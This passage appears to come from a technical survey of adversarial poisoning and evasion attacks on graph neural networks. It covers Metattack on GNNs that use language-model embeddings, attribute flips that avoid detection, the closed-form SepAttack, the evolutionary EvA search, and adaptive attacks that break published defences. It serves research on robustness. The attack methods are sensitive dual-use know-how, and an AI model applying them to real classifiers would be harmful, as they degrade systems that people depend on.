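Most of these victims represent a paper by the words it contains. A newer kind of GNN uses a language model to turn each node's text into a vector, or embedding, and then trains on the embeddings. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), Ma, Wang and Yan combined eight ways to produce embeddings with three GNNs to make 24 victim models. They chose widely used older language models, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, so that their results could be compared with earlier work.

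In a gray-box setting, Ma and colleagues ran Metattack with budgets of 5% and 20% on four graphs, then trained the victim models on the altered edges and the original texts. The table shows the results for a GCN at the 20% budget. For each graph, one row shows a baseline with simple word-based attributes, and the other shows the language-model method with the highest accuracy after the attack. E5-Large is an embedding model, and TAPE has GPT-3.5 explain each text before a smaller model encodes it. The clean accuracies are calculated from the relative drops that Ma and colleagues report.

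| Graph | Attributes | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Word-based | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| | E5-Large | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| PubMed | Word-based | 86.2% | 74.1% |
| | TAPE | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Amazon products (subset) | Word-based | 65.9% | 63.8% |
| | TAPE | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| Papers from 2023 onwards (subset) | Word-based | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| | TAPE | 74.5% | 71.3% |

The better embeddings made the GCN more robust, but much of the gap after the attack existed before it. On the Amazon graph, TAPE led by 19.9 percentage points on clean data and 20.5 on poisoned data, so almost none of its lead came from resistance to the attack. The evidence for added robustness is stronger on PubMed, where the lead grew from 6.9 points to 10.8.

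Some language models did worse than the baseline. On PubMed, a GCN with LLaMA-2 embeddings lost 16.9% of its accuracy, compared with 14.0% for the baseline. On Cora, ModernBert's embeddings left the GCN with 72.4% accuracy, compared with the baseline's 74.6%. The choice of GNN also mattered. With word-based attributes on PubMed, GraphSAGE lost only 6.1% of its accuracy, perhaps because it keeps each node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours.

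Language models may have seen the older benchmarks, including the correct classes, during their own training, which could make them look robust, so Ma and colleagues included the graph of recent papers. They also fine-tuned E5-Large on training sets with increasing shares of the test data. The leaked data raised accuracy under attack, but the relative drop stayed about the same, so leakage probably doesn't explain the robustness.

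A more serious limitation is that Metattack generated one poisoned graph without access to the victim's embeddings, so the study measures how well the edits transfer. An attacker who trained a surrogate on similar embeddings might choose more harmful edges.

The attacker could also edit the texts. On PubMed, rewriting sentences in the training texts after applying Metattack's flips lowered the accuracy of the GCN with E5-Large by a further 7.6 points, to 77.1%. The same rewriting lowered the word-based baseline's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

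## Editing node attributes

Attribute attacks change entries of $X$ and leave the edges alone. An attacker who can't create or delete links may still control what a node contains. For example, a scholar writes the abstract of his own paper, even though he can't make strangers cite it.

In Citeseer, the attributes are binary, so an edit is a bit flip and the attacker must choose among discrete edits, as with edges. PubMed uses TF-IDF scores, which rise with the number of times a word occurs in a paper and fall with the number of papers that contain it. These scores are continuous, as are language-model embeddings, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps without rounding. But limiting the number of edits no longer constrains the attacker, who could change a single entry enormously, so the budget must limit the size of the change.

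The attack budget usually bounds a norm, $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to a node's attributes. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, $L_2$ is the vector's ordinary length, and $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute change. The same $\epsilon$ allows very different attacks under each norm. Changing all 768 entries of an embedding by 0.1 stays within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, but gives an $L_2$ norm of about 2.8 and an $L_1$ norm of 76.8. In *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024) ran PGD with $\epsilon=0.1$ on a graph they built from the text dataset Hellaswag. Accuracy after the attack was 95.5% under $L_1$, 83.3% under $L_2$ and 30.3% under $L_\infty$, the order one would expect from the sizes of the budgets alone.

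### How a changed word reaches other nodes

A two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of that node, so a bit flip can also affect predictions for nodes that the attacker can't edit.

For the linearised GCN, changing the attributes of node $u$ by $\Delta X_u$ changes the class scores of node $v$ by

$$[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,\Delta X_u W.$$

The first factor is how much of the change reaches $v$, and $W$ converts it into class scores. Suppose three papers form a chain, 1–2–3, with no other links. For paper 1, the factor is $5/12\approx0.42$ for a change to its own attributes, 0.34 for a change to paper 2 and $1/6\approx0.17$ for a change to paper 3. Adding a word to paper 3 therefore has 40% of the effect on paper 1's class scores that adding the same word to paper 1 has.

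Attribute flips are also easier to score than edge flips. For a target $v_0$ and a wrong class $c$, the gradient of Nettack's loss is

$$\Upsilon_{ui}=[\hat A^2]_{v_0u}\,\big(W_{ic}-W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\big).$$

An edge flip changes node degrees, which changes the effects of other flips. Attribute flips do not change $\hat A$, so on the linear surrogate their effects add up for a given wrong class. The gradient then gives the exact effect of each flip, and the attacker can find the best $\Delta$ flips by sorting. The attacker repeats this for each wrong class and keeps the best result. A pure attribute attack on this surrogate therefore involves no hard combinatorial problem and needs no relaxation.

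### Which words may the attacker add?

An odd word in an abstract could reveal the attack, so Zügner and colleagues let Nettack add a word only if it fits the words already there. Checking the word's overall frequency wouldn't be enough, because one more occurrence hardly changes that frequency, even if the word has never appeared alongside the paper's other words.

They build a network of words in which two words have a link if at least one paper contains both. Let $E_{ij}=1$ if words $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise, let $d_j$ be the number of links of word $j$, and let $S_u$ be the set of words originally in paper $u$. Now pick one of the paper's words at random and follow one of its links at random. The chance of landing on word $i$ is

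$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

The attacker may add word $i$ only if this chance is more than half of its maximum, which a word linked to everything in $S_u$ would reach.

Suppose an abstract contains "bayesian", with 10 links, "inference", with 20, and "method", with 500. They contribute 0.1, 0.05 and 0.002 to the sum, for a total of 0.152, and a new word needs more than half of that, 0.076. A word that has appeared with "bayesian" qualifies, but one that has appeared with only "inference" and "method" does not, because it reaches 0.052. Rare words count for more because almost any word could appear alongside "method".

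The attacker may always remove words, because removal creates no new combinations. The rule for additions depends only on the paper's original words, so the attacker can list all permitted additions before the attack starts. However, the rule does not cover pairs of added words, so the attacker may add two permitted words to an abstract even if no paper has ever used them together.

On Cora-ML, the rule changed which words Nettack edited. The words it changed most often in papers on neural networks included "david", which did not occur in that class at all, when the rule was off, whereas under the rule they included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", which each occurred at least 25 times. Nettack still succeeded under both this rule and the limit on the degree distribution. But the rule doesn't test whether a sentence containing the new word would make sense.

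### When the gradient misjudges a bit

In the full GCN, the gradient no longer gives the exact effect of a flip. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the sum is $-0.2$ and a missing word would add 0.5. The gradient is zero, because a tiny increase leaves the unit off, but adding the whole word raises the output to 0.3. The gradient can also overestimate the effect. If the sum is 0.1 and the attacker removes a word that contributes 0.5, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.5, but the output falls by only 0.1, to zero.

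Integrated gradients correct the first error if only that word varies. As the word goes from absent to present, the gradient is 0 for the first 40% of the way and 0.5 for the rest, so its average is exactly 0.3. But as with edges, Wu and colleagues vary all the entries together, and for additions the path starts with every paper containing every word.

This can bring the error back. Suppose adding a second missing word would subtract 1 from the same sum. With both words present, the sum is $-0.7$, and it rises to $-0.2$ as the path approaches the real paper. The unit stays off along the whole path, so the integrated gradient for the first word is again wrongly zero. It is unclear how often this happens in trained GNNs. Wu and colleagues tested attacks that could flip both edges and attributes, so their results don't show how well the method ranks attributes alone.

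### Is a word worth as much as an edge?

Edge flips usually do more damage than attribute flips. Zügner and colleagues compared versions of Nettack that could flip only attributes, only edges, or both. Edge flips raised the surrogate's loss more than attribute flips did, and combining the two was most effective, needing about three edits to cause a misclassification. Wu and colleagues found that attribute flips alone generally failed to change the target's class. In one of their examples, Nettack could use both kinds of edit on a node with three neighbours, but it removed one edge, added two and flipped no attributes.

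According to Wu and colleagues, edge edits have more effect than attribute edits because each one changes more. A new edge brings in all of a neighbour's words at once, while a bit flip changes a single word, and the target's other neighbours can mask that change.

Metattack did no better when it could flip attribute bits as well as edges. With a 10% budget on Citeseer, it made a retrained GCN misclassify 37.2% of the nodes with both kinds of flip and 38.6% with edge flips alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise. If it is real, one explanation is that some bit flips did less harm than edge flips but used as much of the budget. The attack could have flipped only edges, but it chose the flip with the highest meta-gradient at each step, so the meta-gradient may have overrated those bit flips.

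These comparisons all use a shared budget that counts every edit equally:

$$\sum_{u,i}|X'_{ui}-X_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A'_{uv}-A_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

A real attacker may not find attribute edits and edge edits equally easy. In a citation network, an attacker can add a word to his own abstract in seconds but may be unable to add a citation to someone else's paper. Xu, Lanier and colleagues make a similar point about social networks, where users largely control their own data but not the wider graph.

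A more realistic budget would give each kind of edit its own weight, and the attacker would then compare damage per unit of budget. Suppose an edge flip raises the loss by 1 and a bit flip raises it by 0.3. The edge flip is the better choice at equal weights, but the bit flip is better if an edge flip uses more than about 3.3 times as much of the budget. Nettack's ablation therefore shows which edits do more damage each, but not which attack would use less of a realistic budget.

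### Poisoning attributes that come from text

Xu, Lanier and colleagues studied attribute poisoning with the edges fixed. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each Hellaswag text into an embedding of 768 numbers, and linked texts whose embeddings were similar. Nettack had a modest effect, and Metattack left the results almost unchanged.

They then tried two attacks that change every embedding in the graph. The first moves each embedding $e_i$ towards the average $\bar e$:

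$$\tilde e_i=(1-\lambda)e_i+\lambda\bar e.$$

On Cora, accuracy was still 91.5% at $\lambda=0.9$, which shrinks the differences between nodes' attributes to a tenth of their original size, but it fell to 31.3% at $\lambda=0.92$. The attributes become identical only at $\lambda=1$. Below that, a model could undo the attack by multiplying the differences by $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the sudden drop can't come from a loss of information. The training procedure probably didn't work well with very small differences, in which case rescaling the attributes before training might be an adequate defence.

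The second attack uses contrastive learning to push the altered embeddings towards one another and away from the originals. It lowered a GCN's accuracy from 65.3% to 30.8% on Citeseer and from 92.4% to 56.1% on Hellaswag. However, Xu, Lanier and colleagues report that a poisoned model still had about 90% accuracy on clean validation data. Its weights were evidently still good, so most of the damage must have come from the altered inputs. Metattack had the opposite result on Cora-ML, where restoring the clean graph didn't repair the model.

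These numbers may be unreliable. Accuracy under PGD on Cora is 1.0% in one table and 76.1% in another, with the same norm and the same $\epsilon$. The GCN's clean accuracy on Cora, 93.9%, is about ten points higher than in most other studies. Both this figure and the validation accuracy match those of a different model on Hellaswag to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Xu, Lanier and colleagues conclude that test-time attacks are more effective than poisoning, but the budgets for the two were unrelated, so the comparison provides little evidence for this.

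### A closed-form attack

The attacker can sometimes replace the search with a formula. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived one for attribute attacks on a whole graph. They measure damage by how much the attack changes the class scores, whether or not any prediction changes. In an $L$-layer GCN without the nonlinearities, the attack changes the scores by $\hat A^L\Delta X\,W$.

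They then relax the budget. Each bit flip changes an entry by $1$ or $-1$, so $\gamma$ flips have a squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) of exactly $\gamma$. The relaxed attacker may use any change within that limit:

$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \|\hat A^L\Delta X\,W\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. This relaxation is looser than the one PGD uses for edges, which keeps every flip between 0 and 1. It lets the attacker lower an attribute that is already 0.

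The best solution is a product of two vectors of length 1:

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt\gamma\;v\,w^\top,\qquad v_i\propto\sqrt{\tilde d_i}.$$

The vector $w$ is the combination of attributes that $W$ amplifies most. No solution can do better, because the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Here $\hat A^L$ has norm 1, $\Delta X$ has norm at most $\sqrt\gamma$, and $v$ and $w$ together reach the resulting bound. Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle because $v$ depends only on the graph and $w$ only on the weights. A node with 15 neighbours is changed twice as much as a node with three, since $\sqrt{16}=2\sqrt4$.

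The attack moves all nodes' scores in the same direction, with the largest shifts at high-degree nodes. It does not use each node's distance from the decision boundary, which mattered a great deal in global edge attacks.

The optimal value isn't always an upper bound for the real, nonlinear GCN, although Mafi and colleagues claim it is. In one counterexample, an isolated node has a single binary attribute $x$. One hidden unit computes $\max(x,0)$, another computes $\max(-x,0)$, and the output is their sum. Without the nonlinearities, the output is $x-x=0$, so the bound is zero. The real output is $|x|$, which changes from 0 to 1 when the attacker flips $x$ from 0 to 1.

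### Turning the formula into bit flips

To obtain whole flips, Mafi and colleagues multiply the entry for a node in $v$ by the entry for an attribute in $w$. The sign of the product determines whether to raise or lower the bit. They discard impossible flips, such as removing an absent word, and make the $\gamma$ flips with the largest scores.

For a single target, $v$ becomes the target's column of $\hat A^L$, restricted to nodes the attacker can edit, and $w$ becomes the difference between the columns of $W$ for the runner-up class and the true class. With two layers, the product is proportional to $\Upsilon_{ui}$, the score that Nettack uses for attributes. The closed-form attack, SepAttack, and Nettack should therefore choose the same bits given the same weights, classes and constraints.

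Their results nevertheless differ. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified when each attack could change only the target's own attributes.

| | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | Citeseer, 1 flip | Citeseer, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 13.0% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| Nettack | 8.0% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Each percentage covers 40 targets in each of five runs, so SepAttack's lead over Nettack on Cora with five flips is seven successes (46 against 39). SepAttack uses the victim's weights, while Nettack normally trains a separate surrogate. That difference could explain the gap, and so could the co-occurrence rule, because Mafi and colleagues don't say whether Nettack had to obey it. The integrated-gradients attack used only three steps along the path, while an example by Wu and colleagues used 20, so this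 is not a test of the method at its best. Even SepAttack failed on more than three quarters of the targets with five flips, which supports the view that single words are weak edits.

SepAttack was also faster than Nettack, taking about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora compared with 352. Both rank attributes by the same simple formula, so much of this difference probably comes from the implementation.

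The attacks on whole graphs used a Frobenius norm of 10. Mafi and colleagues do not describe any rounding for these tests, even on Cora and Citeseer, where the attributes are binary. The table gives the drop in a GCN's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | SepAttack | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
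| PubMed | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage than SepAttack on every graph, so the optimum for the linearised problem is not the optimum for the real GCN. We also can't infer the effect of whole flips from the Cora result. A change with a norm of 10 is equivalent in size to 100 flips, but SepAttack spreads it over 3.9 million entries, so a typical entry changes by about 0.005.

SepAttack beat PGD on three small graphs in which neighbouring nodes mostly differ in class. But Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix was above 2 on these graphs. The symmetric matrix in their theorem can't have an eigenvalue above 1, so the theorem evidently doesn't cover these tests.

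Weighting the changes by node degree matters less than the theory might suggest. Giving every node an equal change instead reduced the damage by only 3 to 10 points. Random node weights nearly eliminated the damage on Cora, probably because their signs were also random, so the changes at neighbouring nodes cancelled out. Changing all the nodes in the same direction seems to matter more than making larger changes to high-degree nodes.

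The effect of a norm budget also depends on the scale of the attributes. With the same budget on Cora, SepAttack left a GCN with 65.4% accuracy in one experiment and 16.0% in another that used a different training split. The split alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. If the second experiment also scaled the attributes down, the same budget would have allowed a much larger relative change.

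### Could anyone write the edited text?

Flipping a bit that records whether a word is present corresponds fairly clearly to adding the word to the abstract or rewriting the sentences that contain it to remove it. TF-IDF scores can change in fewer ways than a norm budget implies, because they can't be negative and a word must occur a whole number of times. SepAttack's formula includes neither limit.

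Embeddings are a harder case. A language model such as BERT gives each text one embedding, so the texts up to a certain length correspond to a finite set of points in a 768-dimensional space. PGD will almost never land on one of them. The text with the nearest embedding may be outside the budget, mean something quite different or fail to mislead the GNN. Xu, Lanier and colleagues list converting altered embeddings back into coherent text as future work. They also held the Hellaswag edges fixed, although they had built them from the embeddings. If the victim rebuilt the graph from edited texts, some edges would change too.

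The norm-bounded results don't give a reliable worst case for text either, because changing a few words might move the embedding by more than $\epsilon$, the largest change tested.

Editing the text directly, as Ma, Wang and Yan did when they rewrote sentences on PubMed, avoids this problem because the result is always real text. Mafi and colleagues also mention WTGIA, a 2024 attack that uses word frequencies to add new nodes to graphs with text attributes. But an attacker who works with text can't follow the gradient to a nearby vector and must again do a discrete search, this time over words and sentences.

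## How close the relaxed attacks come to the strongest edits

No computer could try every set of 399 edge flips on Cora-ML, so nobody knows which set would do the most damage to a GCN. Researchers therefore can't directly measure how far a relaxed attack falls short of the best one, and can only compare it with other attacks. For several years, the strongest of these also relied on gradients. Akhondzadeh and colleagues have since built an attack that doesn't use gradients, and it finds much more harmful edits on small graphs.

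### Where a relaxed attack loses strength

The relaxation gap is the difference in damage between the best set of whole flips and the set that an attacker gets by relaxing the problem and rounding the result. Let $\mathcal L(s)$ be the attacker's loss, $\mathcal S$ the relaxed set that PGD searches and $\hat s$ the rounded solution. Then

$$\max_{s\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L(s)\ \ge\ \max_{s\in\mathcal S\cap\{0,1\}^n}\mathcal L(s)\ \ge\ \mathcal L(\hat s).$$

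The middle term is the loss under the best discrete attack, so the gap is the middle term minus the last. The first term is at least as large as the middle one because $\mathcal S$ contains every permitted set of whole flips. An attacker who could solve the relaxed problem exactly would therefore have an upper limit on the damage any permitted attack could do. PGD doesn't provide this limit because it may stop where no small step raises the loss, even though a distant set of whole flips gives a higher loss.

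For example, suppose the loss for two flips is $s_1s_2-0.1(s_1+s_2)$. Each flip alone lowers the loss by 0.1, but the two together raise it by 0.8. PGD starts with no flips, where both derivatives are $-0.1$, so it never moves. Exact scores for single flips are also $-0.1$, so they wouldn't help either. Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for pairs like this on Cora-ML by sampling edges that share an endpoint, and found several for each node. They don't report how many samples this took, so the experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

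Rounding can weaken the attack further. A partial insertion may do more harm on the fractional graph than whole insertions do on average, and a random draw may leave part of the budget unused.

Two other weaknesses would also affect an attacker who searched only whole flips, so the relaxation does not cause them. The loss may not track accuracy. For example, an attack that uses cross-entropy may use its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. In a gray-box attack, the edits that work best against the surrogate model may work poorly against the victim.

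Any successful attack gives a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, or equivalently an upper bound on its robustness, because the strongest attack must do at least as much damage. A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that no edits within the budget can change a prediction.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how far an attack falls short of the strongest possible one. If one attack lowers accuracy to 66% and another lowers it to 53% with the same budget, the first falls at least 13 percentage points short.

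### Breeding lists of flips

EvA, the attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, combines the better ones and randomly changes the results. In most of their experiments, the population had 1,024 candidates and the search ran for 500 generations.

They number all the node pairs in the graph and represent each candidate as a list of these numbers, with one entry for each flip in the budget. A candidate can't exceed the budget because its list has a fixed length. It can contain the same pair twice, in which case it makes fewer flips than the budget allows. Each generation has four steps:

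1. Apply each candidate's flips to the graph, run the GNN and record its accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower accuracy means a fitter candidate.
2. Keep the best candidates. To choose parents for new ones, repeatedly draw two candidates at random and take the fitter of the two.
3. Cross the parents by cutting their lists at the same places and joining alternate pieces. With a single cut in the middle, the lists (12, 407, 90, 5) and (33, 8, 251, 64) produce (12, 407, 251, 64). The experiments used 30 cuts.
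4. Mutate the new lists by replacing each entry with a different pair with a probability of 1%.

When EvA mutates a candidate attack, at least one end of each new edge must be an attacked node that the GNN still classifies correctly, and the other end can be any node. A mutation that could choose any pair in the graph would waste many attempts on edges too far from the attacked nodes to affect them.

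EvA needs no derivatives, so the attacker can use accuracy itself as the objective. For a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and doesn't show whether a candidate is close to succeeding, so EvA uses the tanh margin.

The lists also save memory. A candidate for the arXiv graph would need about 14 billion entries if it stored a 0 or 1 for every node pair, but its list needs only one entry per flip. To save time, the program combines many altered copies of the graph into one large graph, with no edges between the copies, and runs the GNN on all of them in a single pass.

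### How much damage the gradient attacks missed

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested EvA in the inductive setting, where the defender can't memorise the clean graph. They attacked the test set, which contained 10% of the nodes, and set the budget as a percentage of the edges that touch those nodes. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, averaged over five data splits. Without an attack, it was 81.1%.

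| Budget | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA | 74.8% | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 35.4% |

The 5% budget comes to about 80 flips for 281 test nodes. EvA caused about 79 additional errors with these flips, and PR-BCD caused about 41. A single flip can affect several nodes, so an attack could cause more than one error per flip, and even EvA may be well short of the strongest attack.

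With a 10% budget, EvA lowered the GCN's accuracy to 58.3% on Citeseer and 42.9% on PubMed, while PR-BCD lowered it to 74.3% and 55.5%. The difference was largest for a graph attention network on Cora-ML, where accuracy fell to 49.6% under PR-BCD and 15.3% under EvA. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, across their experiments, EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

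They also tested which parts of EvA matter. The plain version in the table resembles Dai and colleagues' 2018 genetic attack, which uses a log-likelihood as its objective.

| Accuracy on Cora-ML | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain genetic algorithm | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| With better mutation | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| With accuracy as the objective | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| EvA (both) | 53.0% | 42.0% |

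Without the change of objective, the genetic algorithm is weaker than PR-BCD, so evolution alone doesn't explain EvA's success. But EvA was only slightly weaker when it used the tanh margin, the loss that PR-BCD already uses, so most of its lead over PR-BCD must come from the search. The comparison doesn't show how much of the weakness in PR-BCD's search comes from a poor fractional solution and how much from rounding.

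Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave PR-BCD more computation by increasing its block size from 500 node pairs to four million and running it for more steps, but it did not noticeably improve. EvA did improve with a larger population and more generations.

EvA also used more of its budget on nodes with wide margins and many neighbours, partly because it misclassified more nodes and so eventually had to reach the harder ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule that an attacker should start with the easiest nodes, because that rule assumes that the attacked nodes don't influence one another.

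Attacks on single nodes show more clearly how flips interact. PR-BCD did better than EvA when each could make only one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per target on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. An attacker limited to one flip needs neither method, because he can try all 2,809 flips of node pairs that include the target.

### What gradients are still good for

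EvA does more damage than PR-BCD but needs far more evaluations of the model. A population of 1,024 over 500 generations requires 512,000 evaluations, while PR-BCD used 600 gradient steps. Evaluating the candidates together on a GPU makes this practical. On PubMed, the two attacks did similar damage when both were limited to the same time of under a minute, and EvA did more damage when the limit was longer.

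A real attacker could find the evaluations much harder to get. EvA is technically a black-box attack because it doesn't need the victim's weights, but it needs the victim's predictions on hundreds of thousands of altered graphs. To compute accuracy, the attacker also needs labels for the attacked nodes, or good guesses at them. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many evaluations may be unrealistic, and they leave a version that needs fewer queries to future work.

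The gradient's main advantage is that it scores many possible edits at once. In the Cora-ML tests, each backward pass scored 500,000 node pairs for PR-BCD. EvA gets one number for each candidate set of 80 flips, with no indication of which flips were effective. This difference matters more as the graph and the budget grow, and EvA's lead shrinks or disappears in several of the harder tests. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after each attack.

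| | Gradient attack | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, transductive, 20% budget | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| PubMed, limit on each node's new edges, 20% budget | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| Amazon computers, 10% budget | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| arXiv, 1% budget | 66.3% | 66.9% |

The gradient attack is PR-BCD, except in the PubMed test, which uses a version that limits how much a node's degree can grow. Only the PubMed difference is clearly larger than the variation between data splits. That difference contradicts the claim by Akhondzadeh and colleagues that EvA is consistently better under this limit. With the limit in place, doubling EvA's budget from 10% to 20% lowered accuracy on PubMed by one point, so the search had nearly stopped improving.

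EvA handles large graphs by dividing the attacked nodes into groups and giving each group a share of the budget. It attacks one group at a time and keeps the earlier flips in place. If $M$ is the number of node pairs and the budget is split into $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, this reduces the number of possible lists of flips from $M^{\delta_1+\delta_2}$ to $M^{\delta_1}+M^{\delta_2}$, which makes the search much easier. However, the attacker may miss flips that would help against both groups.

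On arXiv with a 5% budget, EvA reduced accuracy to 65.2% without dividing the nodes and to 51.6% with the division. Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD much stronger, although EvA was still the stronger attack. With this change, both attacks did more damage than ordinary PR-BCD using the largest block that fitted on the GPU. On a large graph, dividing the problem can therefore matter more than whether the attack uses gradients or evolution.

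ArXiv was also the largest graph in the EvA experiments. Gradient attacks have reached graphs with millions of nodes, but nobody has shown that evolutionary attacks would work at that scale. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. An obvious way would be to start the population from PR-BCD's solution or to use gradients to propose mutations.

Evolutionary search has a clearer advantage when the objective has no convenient gradient. For example, some certificates rely on a vote among the model's predictions for many noisy copies of the graph, and a node is certified only if the majority is large enough. EvA can directly minimise the number of certified nodes. On Cora-ML, it greatly reduced this number without changing the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes wouldn't have revealed the attack.

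### Defences that spoil the gradient

So far, the gradient has come from a standard GNN, which is easy to differentiate. Many defended models contain steps that delete edges, apply thresholds or decompose the adjacency matrix, and these steps can make the gradient zero or very unstable. An attack may then fail even though the model is easy to fool.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested how often this had misled researchers. It surveyed 49 published defences and chose seven that covered the main approaches. Most earlier evaluations had used non-adaptive attacks, in which the attacker chooses edits against an ordinary GCN and then applies them to the defended model. The paper instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and chooses edits against it.

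The study combined the results for many budgets into one score. It plotted accuracy against the budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. A score of 0 means no advantage over that model, and 1 means perfect accuracy. The table gives the scores for evasion attacks on Cora-ML.

| Model | What the defence does | Edits chosen against a GCN | Adaptive attack |
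|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar attributes | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | Gives uncertain features less weight | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes | 0.39 | 0.15 |
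| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered attributes | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | 0.40 | 0.29 |

All seven defences look better than the plain GCN in the first column of scores. Under adaptive attacks, three are worse than the GCN, one equals it and two are barely better. GNNGuard falls from second place to second from last. Across all settings, including poisoning and attacks on single nodes, adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average.

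SVD-GCN shows how a defence can distort the gradient. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, $\text{LRA}(A)$, built from the matrix's most important patterns of connection. This filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds. The attacker could try to differentiate through the approximation, but those derivatives are unstable, because a tiny change to the graph can change the patterns a lot. The researchers therefore used a simpler formula while they searched for edits:

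$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W.$$

Here $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $W$ is an estimate of how much of each change would survive the filter. The formula has useful gradients and directs the attack toward edges that the defence keeps. When the resulting edits were applied to the original SVD-GCN, changing 5% of the edges reduced its accuracy to 9%. The adaptive attack mostly connected nodes to others with many neighbours, about 20 on average, compared with two in the attack on a plain GCN.

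So the attacker may need a differentiable stand-in for part of the model as well as for the edges. The work this takes varies widely. The researchers had a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN after half an hour, but needed three days for SVD-GCN. Attacks on some other defences needed several adjustments at once. For ProGNN, for example, they dropped a term from its training loss while searching for edits, switched between copies of the model trained from different random seeds, restarted unsuccessful searches from random points and began one attack from edits found against a plain GCN.

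An attack that doesn't use gradients avoids some of this work. The study's most effective attack on single nodes was a brute-force greedy one, which evaluates the defended model after every possible flip near the target and makes the most damaging flip. PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. PGD was usually the strongest evasion attack on the whole graph, but the study predates EvA.

Some defences still help against EvA. Akhondzadeh and colleagues needed a budget of at least 20% to push a soft-median model's accuracy below that of a model that ignores edges. Training a GCN on PR-BCD's attacks also helped. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, EvA reduced this GCN's accuracy to 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for one trained normally. But PR-BCD reduced the adversarially trained GCN's accuracy only to 64.1%, so a defender who tested only PR-BCD would have overestimated its worst-case accuracy by at least 15 points.

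### Testing the attacks on equal terms

Comparisons also depend on choices other than the attack itself, such as which nodes to target and how carefully to train the victim model. Ngo and colleagues controlled for these choices in a benchmark of more than 453,000 experiments. They tested seven attacks on six graphs, using four ordinary GNNs and several defended ones (eight according to the abstract, nine according to the main text). In two of the graphs, most edges connect nodes of different classes.

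For each of five data splits, they tuned the victim and surrogate models on clean data. They then chose 50 test nodes that the victim classified correctly: ten with the most neighbours, ten with the fewest, ten with the widest margins, ten with the narrowest, and ten at random. With three training runs per split, each reported percentage covers 750 attacks.

The comparison also includes a deliberately simple baseline, L1D-RND, which picks edges based on nodes' degrees and attributes, without gradients or a surrogate model. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified after one edit, without retraining.

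| | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Fast Gradient Attack | 27.9% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 3.3% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 6.8% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 6.8% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 8.1% | 34.5% | 3.1% |

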